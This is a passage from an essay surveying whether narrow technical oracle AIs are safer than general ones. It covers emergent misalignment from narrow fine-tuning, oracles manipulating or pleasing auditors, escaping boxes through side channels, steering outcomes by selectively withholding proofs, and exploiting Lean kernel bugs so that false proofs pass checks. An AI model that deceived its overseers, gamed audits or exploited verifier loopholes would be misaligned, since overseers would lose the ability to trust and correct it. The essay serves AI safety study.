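where *x*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if person *i* receives message *j* and 0 otherwise, *p*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the message wins that person's vote, *c*(*j*) is its cost and *B* is the budget. This is a standard optimisation problem, and a filter for mathematics ought to admit it.

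If the campaign fills in the values of *p* from its own surveys, ordinary optimisation software can solve the problem without knowing anything about people. The campaign may intend harm, but limiting the oracle's domain wouldn't prevent that. If the campaign instead supplies the wording of each message and a profile of each voter, and asks the oracle to estimate *p* as well, the question still looks like applied mathematics, but answering it well requires a human model. A general language model behind the filter has one, while a computer algebra system lacks one however the question is worded.

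A general oracle can also learn about people from the honest technical questions they ask. An engineer who wants to know the drag on a ship's hull has to give the hull's dimensions and the water temperature. Her message may also show her spelling habits, mention a deadline, and include a colleague's comments in the attached code. A general model might use these to work out roughly who employs her and how little time she has to check the answer, which is useful to anything trying to influence her. A program that solves the Navier–Stokes equations receives only the numbers it needs to calculate the drag.

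Recognizing a disguised question about voters takes much the same understanding as answering it, so a filter clever enough to do this would itself have to be a fairly general AI, and the operator would have to trust it too. Filters are still worth having because they stop careless use and make deliberate misuse harder, but they are weak evidence that an oracle is narrow.

### How narrow training can have broad effects

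Fine-tuning a general model on one field can also change how it behaves in others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the reply was code with a security hole, without warning or comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen. It also began telling people that AIs should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving harmful advice in reply to innocent questions.

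The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The figure was about 50% when the experiment used the more capable GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

Their control experiments show that coding as a topic didn't cause the change. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. The researchers suspect that the change depends on the intention the examples seem to show. Other subjects can have the same effect. They cite work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended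 Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

One explanation is that a general model has learned to represent many kinds of author, and that the new examples shift it towards a malicious kind. The model uses the same representation for every subject, so the shift shows up everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. Its researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that carries the broad misalignment and is present before any fine-tuning. When they removed the pattern throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. If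 this explanation is right, the effect depends on the model having learned about people, so it couldn't occur in AlphaFold 2.

The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the effect varies a lot from question to question. Most of the training sets are at least partly artificial, and Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The secure-code results suggest that a company training on *good* medical answers has no special reason to expect misalignment.

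Still, developers don't always know whether their data is good. An engineering firm might fine-tune an oracle on thousands of old designs, some with faults that nobody noticed, and then test it only on engineering. Those tests wouldn't reveal a change in its answers on other subjects. Even wider tests could miss it. Some of Betley and colleagues' models seemed fine on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked for replies formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data. Others gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger word appeared.

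Checking that the data stays on topic doesn't solve this either, because even data on a very narrow subject can transmit misalignment. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

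### The 2012 advice on what to ask

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also advise people who use an oracle to ask specific questions, and to prefer answers that they can check and whose effects they can reverse. A request for a better bulldozer is one example. If "better" means moving more earth per litre of fuel, engineers can build a prototype, measure it and scrap it if it does no better. A request for a plan to end unemployment leaves far more for the oracle to decide, and millions of people may live under the plan before anyone knows whether it worked.

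This advice is sensible, but it only sets rules for users and doesn't limit the system. An oracle that has only ever answered questions about bulldozers may be able to do much more, and its next user may be in a hurry or not care about the rules. Even a question about bulldozers can call on broad abilities. If the manufacturer wants a machine that sells, a general oracle could use what it knows about buyers, and could write its proposal to appeal to the manager who has to approve it. The rules matter most for someone who must use a general oracle anyway.

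### The restriction that the argument needs

The 2012 argument concerns an oracle with great skill in one thing "but little else". This has to be a limit on skill, because the oracle is meant to lack the abilities it would need to cause harm, and filters only make those abilities harder to access.

Limiting an oracle's knowledge or objective is useful as a way to limit its skills. Leaving information about people out of the training data is probably more dependable, since a system can't easily become good at persuasion without having learned anything about people. A narrow objective helps if the developer trains the system from scratch and penalizes unused abilities. Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow objective doesn't ensure that its skills are limited, as the medical model shows.

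An oracle that takes questions in English needs some grasp of English, and with it a little knowledge of the people who speak it, so "little else" can't mean nothing else. The argument still holds as long as the system is too weak outside its field to plan a deception or win over a sceptical reader. One way to decide whether a system qualifies is to ask whether it would fail to write a good version of that campaign speech even if someone removed every filter and instruction and gave it whatever documents it could use.

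## Why an oracle that knows little about people may be safer

An oracle that knows too little about people to write a good campaign speech would also struggle to persuade its operators to do things. If a technical oracle really lacks a model of people, its operators have much less reason to fear manipulation.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, give reasons to be wary of advanced AI that models people. They had general AI in mind, not just oracles, and they don't claim that their arguments are decisive. Most safety research at the time took the opposite approach and tried to teach machines what people want.

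Much of the worry comes from a gap between what people would want after careful reflection and what they approve of with limited time and information. A system that learns from people's reactions learns what they approve of. The harder it optimizes for approval, the further its answers may drift from what people would want on reflection.

### Audits and the taste of the auditors

Suppose a new city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers first run the AI on data for an invented city, then on data for much stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting figures and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the engineers should now give the AI the real city's data and build what it proposes.

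Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether a design's appeal reflects its quality depends partly on what the AI knows. If the AI knows about trains, roads and population density but nothing about reviewers, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, some of the appeal may come from that knowledge. If an attractive bad design is easier to produce than a good one, an AI that aims for approval will tend to produce the bad one. They compare this to an exam, where a student's mark reflects her knowledge of the subject if she studied it, but mostly reflects her skill at exams if she studied only past papers.

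An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and auditors pass 95% of good designs and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they pass 95 good ones and 45 bad ones, so a design that passes has about a 68% chance (95/140) of being good. Now suppose the system has learned what pleases auditors, so that they pass 50% of bad designs. They still pass 95 good designs but also 450 bad ones, and the chance falls to about 17% (95/545). Because 545 designs pass instead of 140, the auditors might well conclude that the system had improved.

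Hiring a second auditor helps a lot when the system knows nothing about auditors. If each auditor passes 5% of bad designs and they make their mistakes independently, a design that passes both audits is good with probability 98%. If each passes half of the bad designs, still independently, the probability is only 29%. It is also hard to believe that the auditors' mistakes are independent when the system has learned what auditors like, because a trick that works on one will often work on the other. If auditors who each pass half of the bad designs always agreed, the second audit would leave the probability at 17%, where it was after the first.

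The comparison may favor the system that knows less about people, because it assumes that both systems produce good designs equally often. An AI that knows how much passengers hate long transfers might plan better routes. But if auditors pass half of its bad designs, about 53% of its designs would have to be good before a passing one deserved as much trust as a passing design from the system that knows less about people. Knowledge of people improves answers much less in fluid dynamics, so a technical oracle loses little without it.

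A model of people wouldn't by itself push the auditors' error rate up to 50%. Something also has to make the system seek approval, as developers do when they train language models to give answers that people rate highly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as evidence that such training teaches models to mislead people. The paper itself studies whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user might still obstruct information for the user's benefit, in which case even a well-meaning system could spoil an audit.

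The experiments support the worry about approval-seeking, but they used language models, which learn about people from their training text. They don't show how a system that started out ignorant of people would respond to the same rewards. Such a system might well learn what its raters like from their ratings, so a developer who wants to keep it ignorant also has to be careful about how she rewards it.

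Leaving out human models also doesn't make an audit completely independent. If engineers reject a visibly flawed design, they will alter the system and try again, and they may stop at a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this but think it matters less, because this process favours misleading designs only when people reject one version and build another, whereas a system with a human model can search for ways to please them every time it works on an answer. Human taste also has almost no bearing on some answers, such as a mathematical proof that a computer program can check.

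### Bugs, and the closeness of modelling to manipulation

Programmers with a sound theory of safe AI can still make mistakes when they write the code. Kumar and Garrabrant picture the intended system surrounded by all the slightly different systems that the programmers might build by accident. Ideally, those systems would be safe too.

A bug may be more likely to cause serious harm if the system knows a lot about what people value. In a toy example, a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, so the system pursues the opposite of its goal. If the goal was to solve puzzles, the system might try to leave puzzles unsolved, which would be annoying but might not hurt anyone. If the goal was a detailed account of human preferences, the system would try to bring about what people most want to avoid. A technical oracle's goal is much closer to solving puzzles, though a bug could still make it give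 wrong answers about a bridge.

Another danger is blackmail. If an AI accurately represents what people care about and wants to protect it, others can threaten those things to influence the AI. This argument is weaker for a boxed oracle, which has no money or machinery to hand over. At most, someone could pressure it to change its answers.

Manipulation is the most relevant danger here. A good model of human psychology would help a system predict which mistakes its operators will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react to its behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". For example, predicting which explanation will help a reader understand a calculation could use much of the same machinery as predicting which explanation will stop her asking questions.

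Garrabrant later explained what he meant by "close" in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He was mainly worried that people inspecting a system couldn't tell whether it was modeling people honestly or manipulating them. He also thought the two were close in the sense that a system doing the first might suddenly start doing the second, but that worried him less. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an honest system that thinks about people from a manipulative one. He therefore preferred to treat any thinking about people as a warning sign.

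Inspectors can check whether an oracle is thinking about people more easily than they can judge its intentions. A physics oracle has little need to think about its readers, so any sign that it was doing so would be suspicious. Inspectors would learn nothing from the same sign in a marketing oracle, because its job is to think about people. This argument depends on Garrabrant's pessimism about future inspection tools. Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system whose task is similar to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

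Modelling people might also give goals to a system that wasn't supposed to have any. To predict a chess master's next move, a program may have to search for good moves itself. Similarly, a system that predicts how people pursue their goals may develop parts that work like agents, and those parts might have goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

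An oracle that models people in detail might also wrong the models themselves. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating beings that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a suffering person might share whatever makes the person's suffering matter, and leaving out human models would make this less likely. This is a reason to avoid human models even if the operators are perfectly safe.

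### Simulated worlds

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider keeping an AI inside a simulated world. They suggest that a simple simulation might be enough to confine an oracle used only for technical questions, but not one that must know how people behave.

To learn how fluids move, the Navier–Stokes oracle needs a simulated world with liquids and gases that obey the right equations, and pipes and wings for them to flow through or around. That world could leave out everything else people have made, including cities and newspapers. An economics oracle would need realistic simulated people or records of real ones, and whatever it learned from them would also help it predict its operators. If the simulated people were detailed enough, they might also raise the worry about mind crime.

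Even in a simple simulation, an oracle would learn some true facts about the outside world, because the simulation's physics has to match real physics for the oracle's answers to be useful. It might also notice shortcuts in the simulation and suspect that somebody designed it. But to persuade the designer, it would need to know much more than that she exists.

Kumar and Garrabrant similarly think an AI is much less likely to develop human models if it learns in a virtual environment that an algorithm generates than if it learns from human text and video. Garrabrant's example in the conversation with Shah was an AI that plays Go. He speculated that methods similar to self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, might also work for mathematics and perhaps physics. But he said he didn't know how to get from there to something as useful as reliable brain-scanning technology.

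### STEM AI

The proposal closest to a very capable technical oracle is "STEM AI", which Evan Hubinger describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to make sure it never processes anything else. The model would then be much less able to trick people than one that had learned in detail how they behave.

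Hubinger first considers *outer alignment*, which is whether the training objective would be safe if a model pursued it perfectly. He thinks it probably wouldn't be. Resources such as computing power help with almost any goal, so the best possible problem-solver would probably seek more of them, which would bring it into conflict with people. A fluid-dynamics oracle of unlimited ability could have the same incentive, regardless of what it knew about psychology.

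Its safety would then depend on *inner alignment*, which concerns the goals that training actually gives the model. Hubinger expects the lack of models of humans to help, partly because a system that models an agent is more likely to become one. But keeping the model's thoughts on technical problems isn't quite enough, because it might build a second model to help solve a problem, and that model might think about subjects that aren't permitted.

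He sees two ways to deal with this. Developers could try to stop the model from forming any internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or they could make sure every such process is myopic, meaning it ignores later gains. Both would require them to understand the model's internal workings very well.

Hubinger is more positive about its uses. He says that such a model could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI through progress on protein folding or nanotechnology, and might cure major diseases. Whether developers could train one competitively would depend on how well machine learning handles technical problems compared with language and robotics.

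However, STEM AI would be almost useless for making other AI systems safe. It isn't supposed to think about people, so it can't think about how to make an AI do what people want. Hubinger worries that its inventions could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be safe. Developers might focus it on a technology that could help, such as emulating a whole human brain on a computer, but he says the benefit is unclear.

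People who only want better turbines can accept this limitation. It is a bigger problem for someone who shares the hope Bostrom expressed in his 2005 mailing list post that an oracle could advise people on how to build more ambitious AI safely.

A compromise would be to give the system a crude model of people instead of none. Arbital calls one version a "behaviorist genie", after the psychologists who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. It could understand material objects and technology very well but model human minds only in limited ways. It might learn, for instance, that a technician presses a button when a light comes on, without any theory of what she thinks the light means. A commenter on Bensinger's transcript suggested capping a system's social understanding at that of a five-year-old while leaving its physical abilities unlimited. Such a cap would be hard to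 enforce, because a system brilliant at physical science might be able to improve a crude theory of people on its own.

### What people would mind

A system that knows nothing about people can't tell what they would object to. If an engineer asks for the cheapest coating that will protect a turbine blade for ten years, the oracle might recommend one that poisons the workers who apply it, because nobody mentioned the workers. Kumar and Garrabrant list this problem among the main difficulties of avoiding human models. Written goals nearly always omit something people care about, and researchers want AI to understand people partly so that it can fill in the gaps.

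This is a smaller problem for an oracle than for a system that acts. A person reads the recommendation before anyone mixes the coating, and a chemist would probably notice that it is toxic. In that case, the oracle's ignorance wastes reviewers' time and makes its answers less useful. The ignorance becomes dangerous when the harm is slow or hard to spot, as with a coating that causes cancer 20 years later. Even then, the audit argument is somewhat reassuring, because the oracle wouldn't have chosen the coating to get past a reviewer.

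Kumar and Garrabrant raise a broader doubt about usefulness. Even if a system without human models could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, it isn't obvious how anyone would use it to create a better future, because its power would be just as available to people who would use it badly. But the 2012 argument is only that a technical oracle is lower-risk than a general one, and a general oracle would also be available to people with bad intentions.

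### How an oracle could learn about people anyway

It's probably impossible to keep an AI system completely ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever wrote them. A set of physics exercises, for example, shows that its writers count in tens and care about bridges, and the order of the exercises suggests what they find difficult. A transit problem contains much more information about people, because transit systems are built for people to use.

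Most of this would be of little help to a manipulator. Knowing that people count in tens, for example, wouldn't help an oracle win over a suspicious engineer. Feedback is more revealing, because it shows how auditors judge the system's answers. In principle, 20 pass-or-fail verdicts could single out one of about a million theories of what auditors look for, if each verdict ruled out half of those remaining. Real verdicts would be much less informative, but a developer who trains the system on thousands of them can't assume that it still knows nothing about auditors.

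Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers a related plan in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. A system that learns to answer questions might find it easier to predict what a person would say than to report what it believes. If developers hid enough information about people, that prediction would become harder, and the system might answer honestly instead.

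Christiano has doubts about this. The system could also game the training by translating what it knows into the way people see the world, and he thinks training it to answer questions already gives it enough information to do that. He also worries more generally that the plan is "security through obscurity", because it works only if a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He says a moderate leak might be harmless, but the situation would make him quite uncomfortable.

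Human oversight creates a similar problem. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant argues that a physics problem may have little to do with people, but if supervisors judge the system's reasoning as well as its results, the system learns what people consider good reasoning. Shah, who had started from the view that a system's task mostly determines how much it models people, accepted this point. He guessed that judging the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up. He guessed it might add only about 1% to a sales or marketing system, which would already be full of such information.

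Developers face a trade-off. Rewarding only results may lead the system to good answers by methods nobody understands, but supervising its reasoning teaches it about the developers. Garrabrant thought these risks were different enough that researchers should work on both, and that hardly anyone was working on AI without human models. Shah thought a plan built on human oversight was more than 100 times as likely to work. He expected that AI would usually learn general reasoning much more easily from people than from scratch.

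Their disagreement is mainly about systems that can do science in general, and the trade-off is less severe for a narrow oracle. Shah mentions AlphaFold as an example of technical AI that works without such supervision. Scientists can compare the structures it predicts with experiments, so developers can reward accuracy without teaching the system how a biologist thinks. Shah also agreed that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

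A capable enough reasoner might still work out a lot about people from a few clues. Drexler's physics system, which never learned language, suggests limits to this, because the laws of physics don't reveal what people fear or whom they trust. Researchers have begun to test how well language models infer facts that developers withheld, and whether narrow systems form their own models of humans, but the results can't show what a far more capable system could do. Such a system might be dangerous without even knowing that its operators are human. In the discussion after Garrabrant and Shah's conversation, one participant suggested that a system able to reason about agents in general might attack whoever was running its box. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents frightening, though less so than reasoning about people. Shah said that anyone who wanted to exclude dangerous kinds of thinking should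 probably exclude reasoning about agents too.

Shah's view of STEM AI depended on how capable the system was. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people would be safer if it knew little about them, because it couldn't deceive them successfully. But he found a much more capable STEM AI far more frightening than an equally capable system trained under human oversight. If it had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly, and nobody would have taught it to care what they want. Garrabrant didn't dispute this. He said he definitely didn't want people to rely on such systems forever, because somebody would have to bring in human values at some point.

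## Answers that can be checked, and correct answers that are dangerous

An oracle's knowledge of people would matter less if users could check every answer it gave. This may sometimes be possible in technical fields. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 3,233 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 53 × 61 is the answer. If an oracle recommends a campaign slogan instead, nobody can be sure it was right before the election, and perhaps not afterwards either.

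The argument for limited domains has a weakness, because even a narrow oracle may have the engineering skill to plant a hidden flaw. Checking would also reduce this weakness if the operators can catch the flaw without trusting the oracle.

### An oracle that only reports proofs

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an extreme version of this idea. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. In this design, people write a theorem in a formal language and the AI looks for a proof. A simple program then checks every step and prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and no one ever reads the proof itself.

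The entry reaches the design through a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, which she thinks is obviously safer than one that acts. Bob replies that its safety still depends on getting its goals right, and that the restriction makes it less powerful. He wants an AI that could protect the world from other dangerous AIs, so an oracle only 0.01% safer than a genie wouldn't be worth the lost power.

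Alice keeps adding precautions. She proposes sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth, but Bob points out that the currents in its circuits also affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. She then proposes running the AI inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about its hardware. Bob says the AI could still manipulate whoever reads the answers. When she offers to tell it nothing about people either, he says it could deduce a great deal from its own code.

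Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and controls their timing, so that a delay can't carry a message. She would use those bits to ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that she couldn't trust the reply, because the oracle might choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI it could cooperate with. So Alice gives up on questions of judgement. The AI will produce only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, and thermite will destroy the checker after it prints its 0 or 1. Bob agrees that this might work, but says that the system is now useless.

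Alice protests that the machine could tell them whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, has a proof, and that it could take mathematics further than people would get in 200 years. Bob accepts that some fields might gain decades. But he thinks research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would gain a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking up theorems, not proving them. If the AI suggested theorems too, it would again have many ways to influence people, and it might hide a trap in a design for future AI.

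Arbital concludes that a restriction strict enough to make an AI safe often leaves it with no obvious use, and advises anyone who proposes a limited AI to say exactly what they would do with it. Bob's point about where most of the work is applies even to engineers with ordinary goals. They rarely start with a theorem, and turning "a blade that lasts ten years" into a theorem may be most of the job.

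### What the oracle can still choose

The design is strong because the theorem determines the answer. If the axioms are sound and a statement is false, no proof of it exists, so the AI can't make a working checker print 1. But the AI can still withhold a proof, and the checker prints 0 whether the AI failed to find one or refused to give it.

A commenter on the entry suggests getting more than one bit from such a system by asking whether a solution exists that starts with 1, then whether one exists that starts with 0, and so on. The same commenter warns that an AI that sometimes declines to answer could cause trouble. For example, suppose engineers want a three-bit setting for a valve, and only 011 and 101 meet their specification. They ask whether a valid setting starts with 0. An honest oracle proves that one does, and two more questions lead them to 011. If the oracle prefers 101, it declines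 to prove the first statement. The engineers assume that no valid setting starts with 0 and end up with 101, so the oracle has chosen the setting even though the checker accepted no false statement.

This hardly matters for a valve with two valid settings, but for a million-bit chip design, the oracle might be choosing among an enormous number of valid designs, some with properties the specification doesn't mention.

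The engineers can remove this choice by demanding a proof for every "no" as well. To prove that no valid setting starts with 0, the oracle must rule out only four possibilities. But with 300 bits, the possibilities would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, and there may be no proof short enough for any checker to read.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof can sometimes replace a written proof that would be too long. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes it as an exchange between a *prover* with unlimited computing power and a *verifier* with limited power, which chooses its questions partly at random. The exchange must have two properties:

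- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability.
- **Soundness:** a cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false statement only with a small probability.

Suppose an oracle claims that two electrical networks are wired differently, so that renaming the terminals of one could never turn it into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such pair, but a verifier can still test the claim. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names of its terminals and asks the oracle which network it picked. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough oracle can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the oracle has to guess. When the test is repeated 20 times, the chance that it guesses right every time is less than one in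 a million.

*iSMC* (2026) describes a program that checks the designs of other systems and certifies its answers interactively. The paper points out that interaction adds power only when the verifier uses randomness. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out all its replies beforehand, and the exchange would be no better than a written proof.

In principle, interactive proofs can settle any question a computer could answer with modest memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. For example, they can show that no valid 300-bit setting starts with 0. The verifier's work is easy, but the prover's may be far too hard for any real AI, and a prover can still refuse to take part.

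*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies these methods to AI safety. In an existing proposal, two AI models debate before a human judge. This assumes that the models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. An interactive proof needs only one AI and doesn't require assuming that it is honest. But many useful computations draw on an outside source, such as human judgement or the web, and earlier results don't automatically apply to them.

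*How to Avoid Debate* proves that single-prover methods can work in two such cases. In the first, the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the outside answers are wrong. In the second, the outside answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that a few of its values determine the rest. For example, two points determine a straight line, so a false third point will lie off it.

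These conditions suit technical questions better than questions about people. Calculating the drag on a ship's hull may need no human judgement, whereas a forecast of whether a slogan will work could depend entirely on one judgement about how voters will react, and an error there would change the result. So the methods give some support to the 2012 argument's distinction between technical and human-centred fields, although someone still has to turn the technical question into a well-defined computation.

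### Checking computer algebra

Computer algebra systems show why even a narrow and completely honest oracle needs checking. Each looks like a single program but is a large collection of algorithms, and Sarma and Hay give examples of the mistakes that result. If a user asks a system to solve (*x* − 1)²/(*x* − 1) = 0, one part of the program may simplify the left side to *x* − 1, and another may then report *x* = 1, where the original expression is undefined. A system may also give the integral of *xⁿ* as *xⁿ*⁺¹/(*n* + 1), which fails when *n* is −1.

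Theorem provers require a justification for every step, so they are much more reliable than computer algebra systems but also harder to use. Sarma and Hay want to combine the two. One of their examples is a proof that *n*⁵ ≤ 5*ⁿ* for every whole number from 5 upwards, which neither the theorem prover Isabelle nor the algebra system Maple could complete alone. Isabelle sets up an argument that if the inequality holds for one number, it also holds for the next, and Maple expands (*n* + 1)⁵ as part of that argument.

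The reliability of combining a prover with a computer algebra system depends on how much of the algebra system's output the prover accepts without checking. Some researchers have built provers on top of algebra systems, which lets the algebra system's mistakes into the proofs. Others have connected existing programs through bridges or shared languages. The safest approach is to build the algebra system inside the prover, as Kaliszyk and Wiedijk did with their HOLCAS system, so that the prover checks each simplification, but this requires rebuilding software that took many hundreds of person-years to write.

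Another option is to check only the answer and ignore how the system found it. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) mentions having an algebra system do a complex calculation and a proof assistant verify a certificate of the result. For an integral, the certificate can be the answer itself, since differentiating it is usually much easier than finding it. A technical oracle's answers could be checked the same way, so its operators wouldn't need to know whether it was honest.

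For results without such a check, Sarma and Hay suggest rough estimates of confidence. People might trust a result more if two independently built systems agree on it, and less if it used computer algebra early on, because a mistake there can spread through more steps.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't confirm that the statement expresses what its author had in mind.

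*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed set of limited size) reaches a maximum. The formal version must also require that the set isn't empty, since otherwise it is false. Another faulty version reverses the order of two phrases, so that "some point is at least as high as every other" becomes "for every point there is some point at least as high". The reversed version is true of any function, because each point is as high as itself. A checker would accept a proof of it, but the proof wouldn't show that the function reaches a maximum.

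Such mistakes are common even in widely used problem sets. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five of these sets for Lean, a proof assistant. Its automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same sets. Of these warnings, 398 came with a mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The total number of warnings isn't an error rate, because it includes false alarms and repeats the same problem across versions.

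Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, and it defines 2 − 3 as zero for natural numbers. So someone who gave Lean the equation (*x* − 1)²/(*x* − 1) = 0 could prove that *x* = 1 solves it, the same wrong answer the algebra system gave.

Expert review helps but doesn't catch every error. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them unsolved research problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet the project has had to correct 291 faulty statements. One of the collection's faults came to light when mathematicians used ChatGPT to write a Lean proof about a conjecture of Paul Erdős. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) explains that the existing Lean statement accidentally allowed a modulus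 of zero. The mathematicians proved several extra facts to make sure that their own version meant what they intended.

AI reviewers can miss these faults too. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that an AI agent missed three false statements in several rounds of its own review. The agent kept trying to restructure the proofs until a person found counterexamples and realized that the statements themselves were wrong.

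A correct formal statement also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. OpenAI recently announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published a Lean version with it. People had written the formal statement of the theorem in advance, for the *Formal Conjectures* collection. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. The bound stated at one step of the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean results need five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean version doesn't show it is right.

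They also show how an AI can repair an argument without anyone noticing. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the model's version might still have believed the faulty one.

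This matters because people want an oracle to explain its answers, not just say yes. An engineer may use an intermediate step from the explanation in her own work, and the checker may never have seen it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about the general case, though, and careful people can still get particular statements right.

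In engineering, there is also a gap between the mathematics and the world. An oracle could prove that, under a given model of corrosion, a coating will protect a turbine blade for ten years. The proof would be valid even if the model described real corrosion poorly or the coating poisoned the workers who applied it.

### Whether the checker works

In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check of a proof, so people have to trust only a little code. In July 2026, the kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will always reach 1.

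The disproof was wrong. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Ramana Kumar's proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and that an independent checker called Nanoda also accepted it. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the bug could have let someone prove any statement, even under the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Nanoda didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and that they had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

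AI models have helped find other flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped a researcher find a kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed a few days earlier, but it didn't affect the recommended checking tool. In August, the developers fixed several more bugs. According to Lean's notes, OpenAI's internal models found one of these and produced two different exploits for it. Nanoda caught both exploits, but it accepted a false proof that used another of the bugs.

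A flaw outside the kernel can be enough to make Lean accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty piece, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the piece was both empty and not empty, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The false proof depended on an option that trusts the compiler. Lean records that option as an extra axiom, so anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen it.

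An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on bugs like these, and Lean remains a very good protection against ordinary mistakes. But Lean has mostly checked honest proofs, so its record is weak evidence of how it would hold up against a brilliant prover looking for loopholes. A mathematics oracle could have the skill to find them without knowing anything about people.

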